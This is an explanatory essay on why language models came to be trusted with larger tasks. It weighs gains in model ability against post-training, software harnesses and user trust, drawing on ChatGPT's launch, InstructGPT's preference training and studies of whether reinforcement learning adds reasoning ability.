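# Why language models are given more responsibility: model ability, training, software harnesses and user trust

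## The question and the terms it depends on

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could take in 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and that its users had to write out examples and formatting to get what they wanted. People typically asked such models for a paragraph. In January 2026, *The Five Levels*, by the programmer Simon Willison, described a small team that left all its programming to AI agents, which are models that act through software as well as writing text. Nobody on the team looked at the code, and some members had more than twenty years' experience building systems that have to be reliable.

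Over those years people gave models larger jobs with more at stake, and checked less of the work before it took effect. A model's *delegated responsibility* is the size and stakes of its work, together with how little of that work a person checks. People disagree about why it grew so much.

### The competing claims

One explanation attributes language models' added responsibility mainly to factors other than their ability. In its strong form, ability barely changed from one GPT generation to the next and only trust grew, much as an employer gives a new hire more to do after the first few months. In its weak form, ability did grow, but the timing of handovers depended on training that made models easier to direct, better software around them, or habit. The rival explanation attributes the added responsibility to measured gains in ability. In its strong form, those gains were enough to cause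 each increase in responsibility, while in its weak form they were necessary but may not have been enough.

The weak forms of the two explanations are compatible. Someone can believe that GPT-3 could never have run a software project and also that people were slow to let later models try. The two explanations then differ only on timing and amounts. The strong form of the second explanation, however, predicts that GPT-3, given the software of 2026 and a trusting user, should be able to do the work that models do in 2026.

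No standard source states the strong form, but Cal Newport came closest in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (August 2025). Newport credited the leaps of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and argued that its returns then diminished. Companies turned to refining models after pretraining, which in Newport's account produced better products but no further large leaps. In a 2025 interview on the radio station WGLT, Newport described the new aim as getting more performance "out of the car we already have". Newport's argument covers only the years after GPT-4 and accepts that the earlier gains were large.

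Progress seemed to have stalled partly because people were comparing GPT-5 with rivals a few months old rather than with GPT-4, as Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* pointed out. The forecast of small practical gains also held up poorly in programming. Newport surveyed more than 300 software developers over the following winter and reports in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* that most had gone from writing their own code to instructing agents.

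In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, owes its quality to the conventional, rule-based program around the model and not to scaling. He cites leaked source code that included a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points. The file shows that Anthropic wrote a good deal of ordinary logic, but Marcus's claim depends on how Claude Code would perform with a much older model, which the file cannot show. Noam Brown of OpenAI takes the opposite view in remarks collected in Latent Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026). He said that engineers once built elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to imitate reasoning, but when models arrived that could reason without such help, these systems often made their results worse.

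### One bug, from pretraining to permission

Suppose a shop's billing program leaves the last item off every invoice because a loop in the code stops one step early. Whatever knowledge of programming a model has comes from pretraining. During pretraining, a computer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, much of it code and discussion of code. The result is a *base model*. Given the faulty function, a base model continues the text, perhaps with another function or a forum post from somebody who has the same problem. If the user instead lays out the faulty code like a textbook exercise and adds the heading "Corrected version", the most likely continuation may well be the fix. Using a prompt in this way to bring out an ability the model already has is called *elicitation*.

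*Post-training is* all the training that comes after pretraining. In one kind, people rate the model's answers and the training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer, so the shop's programmer can write "fix this" and get a fix. In another, the model attempts many tasks that a computer can check, such as making a failing test pass, and the training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

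The programmer still has to find the faulty function, paste it into a chat window, copy the answer back and run the tests. A *harness* automates these steps. It is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and a control loop, and many writers call it a scaffold. A University of Virginia course page lists the tools in Claude Code's harness for navigating a project, which read files, list directories, match file names and search text. When the model's output includes a request, such as a search for "invoice", the harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats through reading, editing and testing until the model's output contains no further request.

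The last term is permission. The same model in the same harness can display its edit and wait for approval, save the change to the shared code, or put it live overnight. The fix is identical in each case, but the permission affects whether anyone looks at it before customers receive their invoices. How much permission is sensible depends partly on how hard it is to undo a mistake. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ExxonMobil, contrasts an agent that saves changes to a code repository, where people can reverse them, with one that sends commands to a chemical plant.

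Much of the disagreement over whether ability grew is about where post-training belongs in this sequence. *Raw ability* means what a model could do under the best known prompting and harness. In the narrow sense, the term covers only the base model, so post-training counts as elicitation, roughly as in Newport's car metaphor. In the broad sense, it covers the model after post-training. Two people can agree on every fact about the billing bug and still disagree about "ability" because they use different senses of the word.

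A common measure of a model's ability is its *time horizon*, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the working time a skilled person needs, so a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. People may give a model less autonomy than it could handle, and this gap is called the *deployment overhang*.

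### Ladders of ability and ladders of responsibility

Several organisations and writers have ranked AI systems on numbered levels, but the levels do not all measure the same thing. On 9 July 2024, according to PYMNTS, OpenAI showed its staff a scale for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. The levels mainly rank ability. Quartz reports that a reasoner is defined as a system that handles basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools. The agents level also involves permission, because an agent can act on a user's behalf for several days but in practice does so only if the user lets it.

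In January 2026, Dan Shapiro, chief executive of Glowforge, published a *responsibility ladder* for programming, which ranks a model's possible roles by what people hand over to it. The table follows Willison's summary of Shapiro's levels.

| Level | Name | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the program, accepting suggestions or pasting in snippets |
| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over unimportant snippets and reviews all of them |
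| 2 | Junior developer | Programs in a pair with the model and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Reviews code full time, while the model generates most of it |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans, and manages the agents |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Designs the system that turns specifications into software, and reads no code |

Shapiro's *The Five Levels* traces the idea to the levels of driving automation that NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, issued in 2013. Those levels have misled people. Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, objected to classifying a car by what its human driver does. In *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, he argued that the scheme encouraged an attitude to "level 2" autopilots that played a small but real role in fatal Tesla crashes.

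Arguments about language models go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a programmer moves from level 1 to level 3 of Shapiro's levels in a month while using the same model. The model's ability has not changed, though it had to be good enough for level 3 all along. Anyone who reads the levels as a scale of ability will wrongly infer that the model improved, while a sceptic who notices that it didn't may wrongly conclude that ability had nothing to do with the move.

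A model can also be given less responsibility while its ability stays the same. Newport describes a senior engineer who began using Claude Code exclusively and guessed that a week's task now took two days. Features generated with it then crashed the company's product twice. Having seen the results of skipping review, the engineer went back to writing most code by hand and kept the model for narrow jobs such as tests. This is one anecdote, but nothing in it suggests that the model had become worse.

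Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, show this separation with a thought experiment. A user asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They keep the model, its tools, its computer and the request the same and change only the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, in order of increasing agent autonomy. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. When the user is a consultant, the same agent plans the research, carries it out and asks the user for feedback.

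Zheng and colleagues turn the distinction into a procedure with two five-level scales. A system's capability level sets the highest autonomy level a company may consider, and the company then chooses a level at or below it according to risk. They place advanced coding agents at the fourth capability level but expect most real applications to run at the first three autonomy levels. *Levels of AGI (2023)*, a Google DeepMind paper, also keeps separate scales for ability and autonomy, and states that growing capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". This is close to the weak form of the first explanation. The three papers establish that practice and ability can differ, but none measures how far practice lags behind.

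### Scale, schlep and systems

In 2023, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asked an early version of the whole question in a Planned Obsolescence post co-drafted with the journalist Kelsey Piper. They divided the sources of progress into scale and schlep. *Scale* means larger models, more data, more computation and more efficient use of all of these. *Schlep*, a Yiddish word for tedious hauling, covers everything else: better prompts, fine-tuning, fact-checking steps, tools such as web search, and ordinary software engineering. Scale and schlep together produce *systems*, the products people use, just as an engine and a lot of further work produce a car.

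Cotra and Piper judged scale to be by far the biggest factor up to that point, but they thought schlep alone could bring major economic change, even if nobody trained a model larger than GPT-4. The effects of the two are hard to measure separately. In their best example, chain-of-thought prompting, a model is told to write out its reasoning before it answers. This takes almost no effort and improves results on many kinds of problem, but it works only on sufficiently large models and helps stronger ones more.

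Their term "schlep" covers both post-training and the harness, so it crosses the boundary of raw ability, which is drawn differently in the narrow and broad senses. It hardly involves trust. They come closest when they remark that ChatGPT differed from its predecessor InstructGPT essentially in presentation, user experience and marketing, and that such things can change what users do on a massive scale.

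### Changing one factor at a time

To get further, we can look for cases where one factor changed while the others stayed roughly fixed, such as when a new model ran in an old harness or users grew bolder between two releases. A factor is necessary for a level of responsibility if that level is unworkable without it. It is sufficient if changing it alone raises the level. Whether a factor is sufficient always depends on the other factors. For example, looser permissions may be enough for a strong model to run unattended for an hour, but they would not have helped GPT-3.

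Some factors work only in combination, as a simple calculation shows. If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) applies this formula to Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that put a model in a loop and left it to pursue a goal. At 95% reliability per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds about 82% of the time. Someone who asks for one step at a time would hardly notice the gain of four percentage points, but in the loop it raises the success rate by 46 points. The formula underestimates agents that can test and repair their work, but it explains how a model could seem barely better in conversation and still become fit for much longer tasks.

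It also means that the question "how much was due to the model?" may have no single answer. Latent Space compares this to an old problem in finance, that of deciding how much of the $3 million a trader makes came from skill and how much from having a seat at a well-connected firm. The answer depends on what one varies. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said of Claude Code that "all the secret sauce, it's all in the model". Yet Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* tells customers that the harness affects the product's performance more than the model does. Both claims can be true, because customers who all use the same model will get different results only because of other things, while Cherny was describing how little code separates the user from the model. Latent Space adds a reason for caution about everyone in this debate, which is that companies praise whichever they sell, models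 or harnesses.

Cases in which only one of these factors changed are scarce. Around Christmas 2025, many engineers felt that coding agents had suddenly begun to work. Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the design behind most language models, found the change "a little hard to pin down" because the harness, the post-training and the pretrained models had all changed at about the same time. McAteer argues that model and harness improved together, but adds that engineers may simply have had time over the holiday to try the new tools. Replacing only the model or only the harness may not separate their effects either. Developers now train some models inside a particular harness, so a different harness may put such a model at a disadvantage. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) also warns that harnesses encode assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these become outdated as models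 improve. An old harness may therefore hide part of a new model's improvement.

Another choice is what to measure. A record of what people have stopped checking is evidence about how much responsibility a model has been given. Feng and colleagues observe that evaluations of agents rely mainly on benchmark scores, which are evidence about ability.

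## ChatGPT in 2022: new training and a new interface on an existing model

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website where anyone could talk to a language model. The company expected little of it. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president reported a million users within five days. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months (Fortune, 2023).

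The people who built ChatGPT said there had been no large jump in ability that would explain this. Their model was a further-trained version of one that OpenAI's customers had been using for most of the year. ChatGPT's launch is therefore the strongest evidence for the view that ability changed little.

### What its makers said

Heaven interviewed four of ChatGPT's makers for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (MIT Technology Review, 2023). John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that the "raw technical capabilities, as assessed by standard benchmarks" did not differ substantially between ChatGPT and earlier models, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously". He added that the underlying models had been available for almost a year through the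 API, which lets developers send text to OpenAI's models from their own programs.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave much the same account in Forbes' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Talks ChatGPT*. He credited a little fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and "the right interaction paradigm". He said many people did not believe this and assumed that ChatGPT must be GPT-4.

Companies seldom play down their own products, so these statements deserve some weight. But they concern ability, and the makers were much less sure why ChatGPT had spread. "Honestly, we don't understand," Leike said of its popularity. Schulman's comparison also relies on standard benchmarks, which mostly score a single answer to each question. In the same interview, he said that ChatGPT inferred more readily what users wanted and that they could get it by going back and forth, an improvement those benchmarks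 would mostly not measure.

### Turning preferences into training

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way as InstructGPT, a family of models that it had made the default for API customers in January 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which starts from GPT-3 and uses the judgements of about 40 contractors, known as labelers.

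In the first step, a labeler writes a good story as a demonstration, and training adjusts GPT-3 to predict that story token by token, as pretraining did with text from the internet. Ouyang and colleagues did this for about 13,000 prompts. The resulting *supervised model* usually writes a story when someone asks for one.

In the second step, a model writes four to nine stories and a labeler ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a separate *reward model*, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. If story A has reward *a* and story B has reward *b*, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is 1 / (1 + *e*ᵇ⁻ᵃ). Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices the labelers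 made. A ranking of nine stories contains 36 such choices, one for each pair of stories.

The third step is reinforcement learning, which involves no labelers. The supervised model writes a new story, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the supervised model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this step. Because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments, too much of this training can produce high-scoring text that reads badly. To limit this, the researchers subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the probability of the answer under the model being trained and *q* is its probability under the original supervised model. The penalty grows as the two models diverge.

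To train ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) added conversations in which a trainer wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts, and converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue. Liam Fedus, another of ChatGPT's developers, told Heaven that this conversational data had "a big positive impact". Cotra and Piper's remark that little separated ChatGPT from InstructGPT therefore leaves out a change in training.

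### A small model that people preferred

The InstructGPT paper also contains striking evidence that training could do more for users than size. Ouyang and colleagues applied their method to versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (weights). The largest was the full GPT-3. They then asked labelers which model's output was better on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of the training.

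Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples of instructions being followed. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

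On standard tests, the small model did not catch up at all. The table gives four results from the same paper, obtained with worked examples in the prompt. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-3, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choose the sensible continuation | 79.1 | 82.0 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
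| SQuAD v2: find the answer in a passage | 69.8 | 69.9 | 58.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP: reason about figures in a passage | 35.3 | 33.3 | 25.4 | 23.9 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 36.8 | 31.4 | 27.7 |

On the first three tests, InstructGPT's training made very little difference at either model size, while size made a difference of roughly ten points or more. In translation, the training lowered scores somewhat. So the training affected labelers' preferences more than a hundredfold difference in size did, but it affected test scores much less.

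The scores would have been worse if Ouyang and colleagues had not mixed some of GPT-3's original pretraining text into the last step of training. With reinforcement learning on preferences alone, the large model fell from 69.8 to 52.0 on SQuAD and from 39.9 to 26.6 in translation. They call such losses an "alignment tax". Adding the pretraining text reversed most of the losses, but with no examples in the prompt, the large model's score on DROP still fell from 27.5 to 15.2.

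### Preference and ability

People may prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with a model's ability. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 produced mystical nonsense about smelly feet. InstructGPT listed several theories about the benefits of eating socks and noted that no hard evidence supported them. Its answer is tidier and more cautious, but it accepts the same false premise.

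Other gains were more substantial. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT's output included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Someone who had to check summaries against the originals would notice that difference, and might reasonably check less as a result.

Whether the gain counts as ability depends on how much GPT-3 could already do with a better prompt. In one example from the paper, when asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced a list of further story assignments, as if continuing a page of homework, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Ouyang and colleagues say that GPT-3 can do tasks like this but needs more careful prompting. In another example, a question about a piece of code, they found that GPT-3 answered about half the time.

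OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), suggested that the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompts alone, because the training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining and so had a limited capacity to teach anything new. The test scores fit this explanation well. The computation argument is weaker, because a stage of training that uses little computation could in principle add substantial new capabilities. Researchers have since debated whether reinforcement learning for reasoning does so.

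The comparison with a prompted GPT-3 is also weak evidence about the limit of GPT-3's raw ability as a base model. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good prompt, and they used the one with the highest reward-model score. GPT-3 still lost 71% of the time, but an hour's search may have missed better prompts. The result is better evidence about ordinary users, who would rarely spend an hour on a prompt and who got much less out of GPT-3 than the researchers did.

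Obsolete uses the broad sense, which includes post-training. It treats following instructions without examples as a capability threshold that InstructGPT crossed and the original GPT-3 did not, and it credits this with bringing generative AI into the mainstream. Obsolete and OpenAI agree about what the training did but disagree about whether to call the result a new ability. The distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether to hand over a task, because a model that has the ability but answers a request with more requests is of no use to them.

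### GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT

Schulman and Leike compared ChatGPT with a newer model than the GPT-3 of 2020, which OpenAI had since replaced, though this was not clear from the models' names. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, a series of models trained on both ordinary text and code that the company had not previously announced. The name InstructGPT covered models built on GPT-3 as well as models built on GPT-3.5, so Fedus's statement that ChatGPT came from the same language model as InstructGPT can only refer to the later kind.

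Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, reconstruct the family from OpenAI's documentation.

| Model | Built on | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | – | Base model of the GPT-3 series, with 175 billion parameters |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | Added training on demonstrations and on the model's own top-rated answers |
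| code-davinci-002 | A descendant of GPT-3 | Trained on text and billions of lines of code; base of the GPT-3.5 series |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Added the same kind of training as for text-davinci-001 |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | Added reinforcement learning from human preferences |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | Optimised for chat |

Ye and colleagues, who worked outside OpenAI, tested all six models on 21 datasets of language understanding, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or picking out the names in a sentence. Their results support Schulman on the later models. They found text-davinci-003 comparable with text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse on two. The chat model gpt-3.5-turbo, which they identify with ChatGPT, was comparable with text-davinci-003. Code-davinci-002, which had no preference training, got some of the best scores.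 Given three examples, it judged opinions in laptop reviews with 97% accuracy, compared with 91% for gpt-3.5-turbo and 86% for text-davinci-003, though Ye and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 reviews.

The differences are larger for earlier models. The original davinci often gave no usable answer unless the prompt ended with a word such as "Answer". Comparing text-davinci-001 with text-davinci-002 is most informative, because OpenAI gave both the same kind of post-training on different base models. Ye and colleagues found text-davinci-001 weaker on most tasks, which suggests that the base model had improved between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI did not publish which tasks its fine-tuning data contained. It may also understate the improvement, since none of the 21 datasets tests programming, where training on code should help most. By Obsolete's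 account, GPT-3 solved nothing on a standard programming benchmark.

Leike's "almost a year" is therefore accurate, but it goes back only to early 2022, when, according to OpenAI, the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finished training. Someone who had tried GPT-3 in 2020 and next tried ChatGPT encountered a new base model, preference training, dialogue training and a chat window all at once. The remarks also cannot cover GPT-4, which came out later in the month of the interview and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. Schulman and Leike's remarks are good evidence about one step in the series, but not about the whole series.

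### Ten months without a ChatGPT

The basic model had been available since early 2022, but nobody turned it into a hit until ChatGPT. The interface may be one reason, since few people will write a program or pay for an API to talk to a model. The training had also changed. VentureBeat reported at ChatGPT's launch that text-davinci-002 had only supervised training, while the new text-davinci-003 was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. For most of 2022, then, API customers who used GPT-3.5 were using a model without reinforcement learning, the third step of the published method.

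OpenAI's own rules also restricted open-ended chatbots. In *Is it allowed if I use the API*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a developer asked about building one and was told no, because people might become attached to it, misuse it or turn to it for medical or legal advice. Futurism describes how OpenAI enforced such rules by cutting off Samantha, a customisable GPT-3 chatbot by the game developer Jason Rohrer that one man had used to imitate his dead fiancée.

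OpenAI then loosened its rules shortly before the launch. According to the change log in its *Usage policies*, developers no longer had to wait for approval of their applications from 25 October 2022, and no longer had to register them from 9 November. The months before ChatGPT are a poor test of whether a chat window alone would have been enough, because a developer who wanted to try one would have had a less suitable model and might have broken the rules. Nobody seems to have given the public the same free website with text-davinci-002 behind it, so the effects of the interface, the training and the price are hard to separate.

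### What people handed over

The number of people who use a model is not part of its delegated responsibility, which changed much less than the number of users when ChatGPT launched. Before the launch, according to Ouyang and colleagues, 46% of a large sample of prompts to InstructGPT were requests for a piece of text, 12% were open questions and 11% were requests for ideas. The early uses of ChatGPT were similar. Altman told Forbes in early 2023 that he found it most useful for summarizing articles and long email threads, and that he also used it for programming questions and debugging.

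In all of these cases, a person read the output before anything happened. ChatGPT at launch could write an email or a function, but it could not send the email or run the function. For programmers, this was the bottom level of Shapiro's ladder, where the person writes the program and pastes in snippets. OpenAI warned that the model sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", so users had reason to keep checking. Some surely didn't, and a bad answer about medicine or law could do harm even though the software only produced text. OpenAI had already worried about this risk with GPT-3, but the launch exposed many more people to it.

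OpenAI used similar reasoning when it decided to release ChatGPT. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, told Heaven that testers had found only the kinds of unwanted output that GPT-3.5 also generated, so the risk seemed acceptable for a research preview. By March 2023 Agarwal thought the stakes were "definitely a lot higher", because Google and Microsoft were putting chatbots into search, where a false statement mattered more than in a playful chat.

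Obsolete associates larger commitments by businesses with the next model, GPT-4. It describes GPT-3.5 as useful for little beyond a proof of concept, and lists Morgan Stanley, Stripe and Duolingo among the companies that built GPT-4 into their products. This is too dismissive of GPT-3.5, since Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that hundreds of applications already used language models. The timing fits the view that businesses were waiting for more capable models. But ChatGPT's popularity could also explain it, because by then it had given large companies a reason to announce something.

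## Reasoning models: does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

The training behind ChatGPT rewarded answers that people preferred. From about 2024, companies also used a stage of post-training that rewards answers a computer can check are correct. This stage produced *reasoning models*, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer and do much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming.

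A base model will also solve some hard problems if it tries often enough, so reinforcement learning may have taught the models something new, or it may only have made rare successes common. It has added raw ability only if a trained model can do something its base model could not do with enough attempts.

### Learning from answers a computer can check

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists outcomes that a program can check, including correct answers, passed tests and valid proofs. Tasks with these outcomes need neither labelers nor a reward model.

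Suppose a training problem has the answer 73. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is 73 and 0 otherwise. If two solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, each solution's *advantage* depends on the difference between its reward and that average. The difference here is +0.75 for a right solution and −0.25 for a wrong one. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. The program doesn't grade the individual steps, but training on thousands of problems strengthens the habits that tend to lead to right answers.

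If all eight solutions are wrong, the average is 0 and so is every advantage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problem. This is the main theoretical reason to suspect that the training only brings out ability the model already has.

### Counting successes over many attempts

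Researchers test that suspicion with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Researchers average this over a set of problems.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises the rate on A to 80%, but it also steers the model away from the unusual approach that B needs, so the rate on B falls to 0.1%.

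| Attempts (*k*) | Base, A | Base, B | Base, average | Trained, A | Trained, B | Trained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 80% | 0.1% | 40% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% | 49% | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 256 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% | 23% | 61% |

Training nearly quadruples the average at one attempt. At ten attempts the two models are almost level, and at 256 the base model is far ahead because it has usually found B by then. If training had also made B more likely, the trained model would have stayed ahead at every *k*. So when a trained model still leads after hundreds of attempts, that is evidence that training added ability.

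The evidence is never conclusive. As *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so "cannot solve" always means "did not solve within this many attempts". A model can also reach the right answer by luck. Many of these studies use the AIME, an American school mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time.

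### The base model catches up

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning only brings ability out comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). For mathematics, they compared four base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. Three of the base models were from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the fourth was a Llama model with 8 billion. The models made up to 1,024 attempts per problem on six benchmarks. The paper also includes similar comparisons on programming and on problems with pictures.

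The trained models solved more problems than the base models when given one attempt at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then moved ahead. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the smallest Qwen base model solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on some of the hardest problems it had answered. In an easier set of school problems, they found at least one sound argument for 24 of 25.

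Others have since found the same pattern. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on 120 AIME problems. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solved 19.8% and its base model 10.3%. With 64 attempts, they solved 51.9% and 43.3%, and with 256, both solved about 61%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts at each.

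Yue and colleagues also concluded that training narrows what a model can solve, but their evidence for this is less consistent. When they trained the smallest Qwen model with six different algorithms, all six versions finished slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, where the base model already solved 96%. On harder problems, three finished slightly ahead and three slightly behind. Longer training did seem to narrow what the model could solve. Over 450 steps of one algorithm, the score on those harder problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3% at one attempt but fell from 69.1% to 63.9% at 256. Read cautiously, these results suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning brings large gains at one attempt and little or nothing at 256.

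This finding applies to reinforcement learning, not to all post-training. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and that model beat its base model at every number of attempts tested.

### Better answers without training

If the ability is already in the base model, a better way of drawing answers from it might achieve the same gains as reinforcement learning. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this idea with a method that never checks whether an answer is right. A language model assigns a probability to every complete answer, and the method selects answers in proportion to that probability raised to the fourth power. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. No computer can list all possible answers, so the program repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite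 everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on how probable the two versions are.

Low-temperature sampling, the more usual method, makes the model favour likely tokens one at a time. Karan and Du's method accounts for what could follow each token, so it can favour a less likely token that leads to one very likely answer. They report these scores, in per cent, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model.

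| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Low-temperature sampling alone achieves two thirds of the improvement in mathematics that reinforcement learning does, with no extra computation. Karan and Du's method comes closer to the full improvement, but the model has to generate almost nine times as many tokens. The method outperforms reinforcement learning on programming, partly because the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

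The method did not carry over to harder problems. Zhang and colleagues applied it to their 4-billion-parameter model and found no consistent gain on the AIME. On MATH500, it recovered only 18% of the gain from training, though their baseline already used a fairly low temperature.

They then looked for the gain in individual tokens. They ran the base model and the trained model side by side on the same text and let the base model write, except where the two models' top choices for the next token differed, when they used the trained model's choice. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90% of the gain from training. Making the base model open with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. But forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's habit of stopping to check, cut its score from 10% to 4.5%. The base model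 could evidently carry out nearly all of the reasoning, but it lacked the ability to choose well at a small number of points, and no simple rule supplied that ability.

### Problems the base model never solved

Critics replied that the training Yue and colleagues had studied was too short or too narrow. NVIDIA's ProRL project (2025) trained a model for thousands of steps. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), this expanded what the model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically puzzles with shapes made of letters. The gains levelled off after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) then resumed the training with 512 attempts at each problem instead of 16, and scores rose again. If one attempt in 200 succeeds, a group of 16 has an 8% chance of containing a success, and a group of 512 has a 92% chance.

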